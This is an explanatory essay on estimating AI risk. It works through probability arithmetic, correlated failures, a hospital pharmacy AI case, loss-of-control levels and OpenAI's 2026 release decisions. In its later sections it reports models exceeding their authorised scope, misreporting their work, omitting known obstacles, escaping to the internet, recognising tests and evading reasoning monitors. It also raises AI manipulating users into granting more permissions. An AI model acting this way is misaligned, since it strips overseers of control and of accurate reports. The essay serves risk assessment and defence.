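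Suppose researchers then made sure that no AI acquired a dangerous goal of its own. P<sub>C</sub> would fall to zero, but the risk would fall only to 1 per cent, because people could still order an obedient AI to do terrible things. The benefit of fixing an AI's motives therefore depends partly on the motives of the people who use it.

Bengio's product is about the whole world over ten years, so a hospital can't use it to judge the AI that orders its pharmacy supplies. For a particular system, we also need to know what opportunities it has and what would stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways AI could fail catastrophically, name seven things to assess in an AI that might act against its makers' intentions:

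| Factor | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Capability | How good is the AI at the tasks that matter? |
| Autonomy | How much does it do before a person looks? |
| External access | Which accounts, machines and people can it reach? |
| Persistence | Does it carry on, and remember, from one day to the next? |
| Strategic competence | Can it anticipate what people will do and change its plans? |
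| Misalignment | How far does its behaviour depart from what the hospital intended? |
| Weakness of safeguards | How likely are the checks and limits to fail? |

The list for misuse is shorter. It leaves out autonomy, persistence and strategic competence, and replaces misalignment with the user's harmful purpose. For example, a technician who steals morphine might ask the AI which orders an auditor is least likely to notice, and the AI needs no autonomy to answer. So the hospital has to assess the same system at least twice, once for what it might do on its own and once for how someone might misuse it.

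Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately give the factors no scales or weights. Their list is a good source of questions, but nobody can use it to calculate that one AI is twice as dangerous as another.

### Where multiplication fails

If we score every factor from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores, a single zero makes the total zero. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that that total is often wrong. An AI that runs for one minute and then forgets everything has no persistence, but it could still send a fatal dose to a ward in that minute. Similarly, an AI with no tools has no direct access to anything, but a nurse may act on what it writes. Assessors should therefore check whether a factor is really zero or just small before scoring it as zero.

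A bigger problem is that the factors affect one another. An agent's goals can lead it to gain new means. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet while pursuing a better test score. If a security team had scored their internet access as zero beforehand, that score would have become wrong once the agents got online.

Multiplication is still correct if we estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier events have happened, which is how Bengio defines his four. It goes wrong when different people estimate the probabilities separately. Suppose a hospital's firewall has a gap on one day in a thousand, and the AI tries to get through it on one day in a hundred. Multiplying gives one escape in 100,000 days. But the AI may try only on days when it thinks it has found a gap. If it is right one time in twenty, it escapes on one day in 2,000, 50 times as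 often.

Averaging can hide the same mistake. Suppose an optimist puts three of the probabilities (that powerful AI arrives, that somebody misdirects it and that our defences fail) at 10 per cent each, and a pessimist puts them all at 90. If we average their answers to each question, we get 50 per cent for each, and multiplying those gives 12.5 per cent. If we multiply each person's answers first, we get 0.1 and 72.9 per cent, which average 36.5. Bengio recommends multiplying first, and the difference matters whenever the people who expect powerful AI soon also doubt our defences.

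#### Copies

Developers can run many copies of an AI, and it is tempting to multiply the danger by the number of copies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing some serious harm when it gets an opportunity, and that a thousand copies get one opportunity each. If what happens to one copy tells us nothing about the others, the chance that at least one does the harm is

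1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> = 0.63, or 63 per cent.

But the copies run the same software. If the 0.1 per cent is the chance that the software has a flaw that would make every copy do the harm, the chance for a thousand copies is still 0.1 per cent. Other cases fall in between.

| Where the 0.1% comes from | Chance of at least one harmful act | Average number of harmful acts, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
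| Separate bad luck for each copy | 63% | 1.6 |
| A 1% chance of a shared flaw, which makes each copy do harm one time in ten | 1% | 100 |
| A 0.1% chance of a shared flaw, which makes every copy do harm | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The expected number of harmful acts is one in every row, so a shared flaw doesn't make the copies safer on average. It makes an accident less likely but larger. If a single success is enough, as it would be for an AI trying to release a germ, copies whose chances are independent are far more dangerous. A shared flaw is worse if the harm comes from many failures at once. A hospital that runs out of morphine can borrow from its neighbours, but not if the same AI has made the same mistake in all of them.

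The table also assumes that the copies learn nothing from each other. If a copy that fails can tell the rest what went wrong, later attempts become more likely to succeed. But an early failure may also alert someone who stops the rest.

The same arithmetic can check Bengio's remark that cutting access to dangerous AI by a factor of a thousand would cut the risk by almost as much. If a million people have access and each has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. With a thousand people it is 0.1 per cent, so the risk falls about 630-fold and Bengio is right in this case. But if 100 million people start with access, catastrophe is almost certain, and cutting access to 100,000 people lowers the chance only to about 10 per cent. Small restrictions may achieve very little when very many people already have the technology.

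Safeguards can share flaws too. Suppose three people check the pharmacy AI's orders and each misses one bad order in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad order in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all read the AI's own summary instead of the order itself, a false summary will fool all three, and one bad order in ten will get through. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that we learn less from the number of safeguards than from what those safeguards depend on.

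### Three cases with the same goal

We compare Oskar, who wants only an exact count of the sand on Boracay, with an AI that has the same goal. We assess one harm, the island's residents losing their homes within a year. All the percentages are invented. Each probability is conditional on the ones above it, so we can multiply them down each column.

| | Oskar | The AI, able only to write text | The same AI with tools, money and robots |
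|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The count and nothing else | The count and nothing else | The count and nothing else |
| Means | His savings, his voice and one body | Whatever its readers do for it | A company's budget, hired staff and earth-moving machines |
| Chance of an attempt to clear the island | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that the attempt would work if nobody intervened | 0.1% | 0.2% | 20% |
| Chance that nobody stops it in time | 20% | 20% | 50% |
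| Chance that the residents lose their homes | 0.001% | 0.002% | 5% |

Oskar and the AI that only writes text are about equally dangerous. The AI gets a slightly higher chance of success because it can talk to many people at once, but a reader who thinks Oskar's ability to act physically matters more could rank him higher without changing the overall assessment much.

The equipped AI is 2,500 times as dangerous as the one that only writes. Its chance of success is 100 times as high, which accounts for most of the difference. But the other two chances also rose, although its goal is the same. It is ten times as likely to try, because trying has become worthwhile, and people are less likely to stop it, because it can work faster and in more places. An assessor who treated the factors as independent would change only the chance of success and get 0.2 per cent, which is 25 times too low.

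Suppose developers give the AI some of the scruples of Nils, the surveyor who would give up if a fisherman wept in front of him. If the scruples cut its chance of trying to a hundredth, the danger from the equipped AI falls from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The text-only AI would also become 100 times safer, but its danger was only 0.002 per cent to begin with, so the residents would hardly benefit.

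An assessor should therefore examine most closely the goals of systems that already have large means. She should also vary the numbers she is least sure of, which for the equipped AI is probably the chance that it tries. A company can count its robots and rehearse a shutdown, but it has no comparable way to find out what an AI would do with a real chance to clear an island.

The table gives a probability for one harm but not its severity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research propose three degrees of loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, based on how many people an event affects, how badly, and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps with great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as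 severe as possible, such as human extinction.

An assessor needs a separate set of estimates for each degree. Evidence that an AI could cut off a city's electricity raises the estimate for bounded loss of control much more than the estimate for extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly criticize arguments that move from a serious disaster to the end of humanity without explaining why nobody would survive or recover.

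### How to limit a system in practice

Stix and colleagues think researchers don't yet understand capabilities and propensities well enough to build a safety procedure on them, so they start with three things that deployers can control: a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The hospital could go through these in that order for its pharmacy AI.

The **deployment context** is what the system is for and where it runs. The hospital first has to decide whether the stakes are high. Stix and colleagues give critical national infrastructure, military use and AI research as examples, and a system that can leave patients without medicine probably belongs with them. Then the hospital looks for failures that could spread. If surgeons schedule operations according to the AI's stock records, a false record could lead to cancelled operations throughout the building. Staff can look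 for such chains of failures on paper, and can also have someone attack the system to see what breaks.

**Affordances.** The hospital checks whether the AI needs each tool for its job. If every supplier takes orders through a website, the AI doesn't need email. If it does need email, the staff list everything the AI could do with an account, including writing to a nurse in the head pharmacist's name, and use permissions to block as much of it as they can. They might allow the AI to write only to six suppliers.

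The hospital gives the AI only the permissions it needs to finish the task, a rule known in computer security as least privilege. Before letting it act with less supervision, the hospital weighs the time this would save against the mistakes a supervisor would have caught.

Stix and colleagues also warn that future AIs may manipulate badly informed users into granting them more affordances and permissions. A tired clerk who has worked happily with the AI for a year is the wrong person to decide whether it needs a payment card. The hospital could require two signatures for any increase, one from somebody who never deals with the AI.

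Signatures help only if the people signing can refuse. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, reviewers need enough information, skill and time, and must be able to say no in practice. A pharmacist who has to approve 400 orders before lunch doesn't have time to check each one and will probably approve them all.

A hospital can start on this procedure today without settling what the AI wants. The procedure also protects against failures unrelated to the AI's goals. Stix and colleagues expect that systems would still sometimes malfunction even if researchers solved the problem of giving AIs the right goals, and a spending limit works just as well against a malfunction as against a bad goal.

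But nobody can list everything that an email account makes possible, and the gaps in the list matter more as the AI gets cleverer, so the procedure is most reliable for weak systems. Stix and colleagues also expect companies to face growing pressure to give AI more tools and more important work. They think this will eventually produce AIs with enough access and ability to escape human control as soon as something goes wrong, and that society is very unlikely to avoid such a threat forever. They don't give a probability. Their argument about pressure is convincing, but their conclusion is much harder to check because it covers an unlimited future.

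#### When to assess it again

An assessment is out of date as soon as one of its entries changes, and some of the changes are easy to overlook.

| Event | What the hospital should reassess |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model with a newer version | Capability and propensity, because old test results may not apply |
| Another department's software starts to read the AI's records | How far a failure could spread |
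| Staff raise a limit or stop checking some of the orders | Permissions, and the chance that somebody stops a mistake in time |
| Neighbouring hospitals adopt the same AI | Failures that would happen everywhere at once |
| The last pharmacist who can do the ordering by hand retires | Whether the hospital could still switch the AI off |
| The same model misbehaves somewhere else | Propensity |

The pharmacist's retirement doesn't change the AI, but as Sienicki and Sienicki note, a right to shut a system down is hard to use without another way to get the work done. The hospital could keep its staff in practice by having them do the ordering themselves for one week a year.

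Reviews also take time. If the developer releases a new version every six weeks and the hospital needs ten weeks to assess one, the hospital will always be using an AI it hasn't finished assessing. It can instead install every second version, or keep the new version's permissions very low until the review is done.

#### Signs that an assessment was wrong

The clearest sign that an assessment is wrong is that the AI does something the assessors had marked as impossible, even if it does no harm. For example, if they thought the AI had no way to contact patients and it sends a patient a polite message about her prescription, their whole list of its affordances (the actions open to it) is suspect.

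A numerical estimate can also be wrong. Suppose the assessors expected one bad order in a thousand, but the staff find three in the first hundred. If the estimate were right, the chance of finding three or more would be less than one in 6,000, so the hospital should discard the estimate.

A clean record is weaker evidence than people tend to think. If three orders in a thousand are bad, there is still a 5 per cent chance that the first thousand will all be good. So a thousand good orders are a reason to doubt that the rate of bad orders is above 0.3 per cent, but they don't show that it is zero.

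The hospital should also worry about checks that never catch anything. Either there is nothing to catch or the check doesn't work, and staff can test the check by submitting a bad order on purpose. They should compare the AI's reports of its actions with the logs and invoices, since any difference suggests that other estimates based on its reports are wrong.

A safeguard can reduce harm and still raise the share of errors that are serious. Suppose that the AI makes 20 errors a year, two of them serious. A new check stops 17 minor errors and one serious one, leaving one of each. Patients are safer, but the share of errors that are serious has risen from 10 to 50 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of the same effect with catastrophes. If a safeguard prevents mostly recoverable ones, those that remain will look worse on average, so assessors should compare the total risk before and after the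 safeguard is added.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI released one powerful model and refused to release its successor. It made both decisions within four weeks, and each required it to assess capability, propensity and safeguards together.

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The condition about tools and access makes this a claim about capability. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and went ahead with the release.

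On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was better than earlier ones in some ways but fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns*, 2026). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

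So a Critical rating for capability didn't prevent a release, but worse behaviour did. That makes sense if OpenAI believed its safeguards could handle a very capable model that mostly followed instructions, but not one that exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it had done. Misreporting is especially damaging because it also weakens the safeguards. A user who would have stopped the model may never find out what it did.

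According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the new model had overcome an earlier problem with laziness. A model that gives up less easily is more useful, but it may also be less inclined to stop at the limits of its instructions. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, but if it did, it would be another case of one factor changing another.

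Outsiders can't easily tell exactly what standard a model had to meet for OpenAI to release it. Jain described the standard as extremely high but gave no figure. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on release. AFP reported that in simulations, Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than two earlier OpenAI models. So OpenAI had not required every new model to behave at least as well as the last one in every respect.

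Cancelling the release also removed only some of the danger. It kept the model away from millions of users, who would have connected it to their files and accounts. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, with no release involved. The company also planned to keep GPT-6.1's base model for further training.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Reviewers consider whether the protections, taken together, are enough for the model's capabilities and access. During training, when the company knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains access to more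 of the world, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour.

This is a sensible way to combine goals and means, since the restrictions are tightest when the company is least sure of the model's goals. It also makes the last review the most important one, because if the company has misjudged the model's behaviour by then, it will have relaxed the isolation because of that mistake.

The successor to the cancelled model appeared on 17 November, along with its safety documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was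 more likely to omit obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, then released GPT-6.2, which was less forthcoming than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 may still be much more forthcoming than GPT-6.1, since the quoted findings compare it with GPT-6 Astra. But a decline in honest reporting was evidently not enough by itself to block a release.

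The blog post argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve. That seems right for a model that is better at recognising tests, since its good scores are weaker evidence about its propensity than the same scores would have been a year earlier. An assessor should therefore allow for a wider range of possible propensities. A hospital that put GPT-6.2 Astra in charge of its pharmacy would also have to count the stock itself, because the model might not report that the morphine never arrived.
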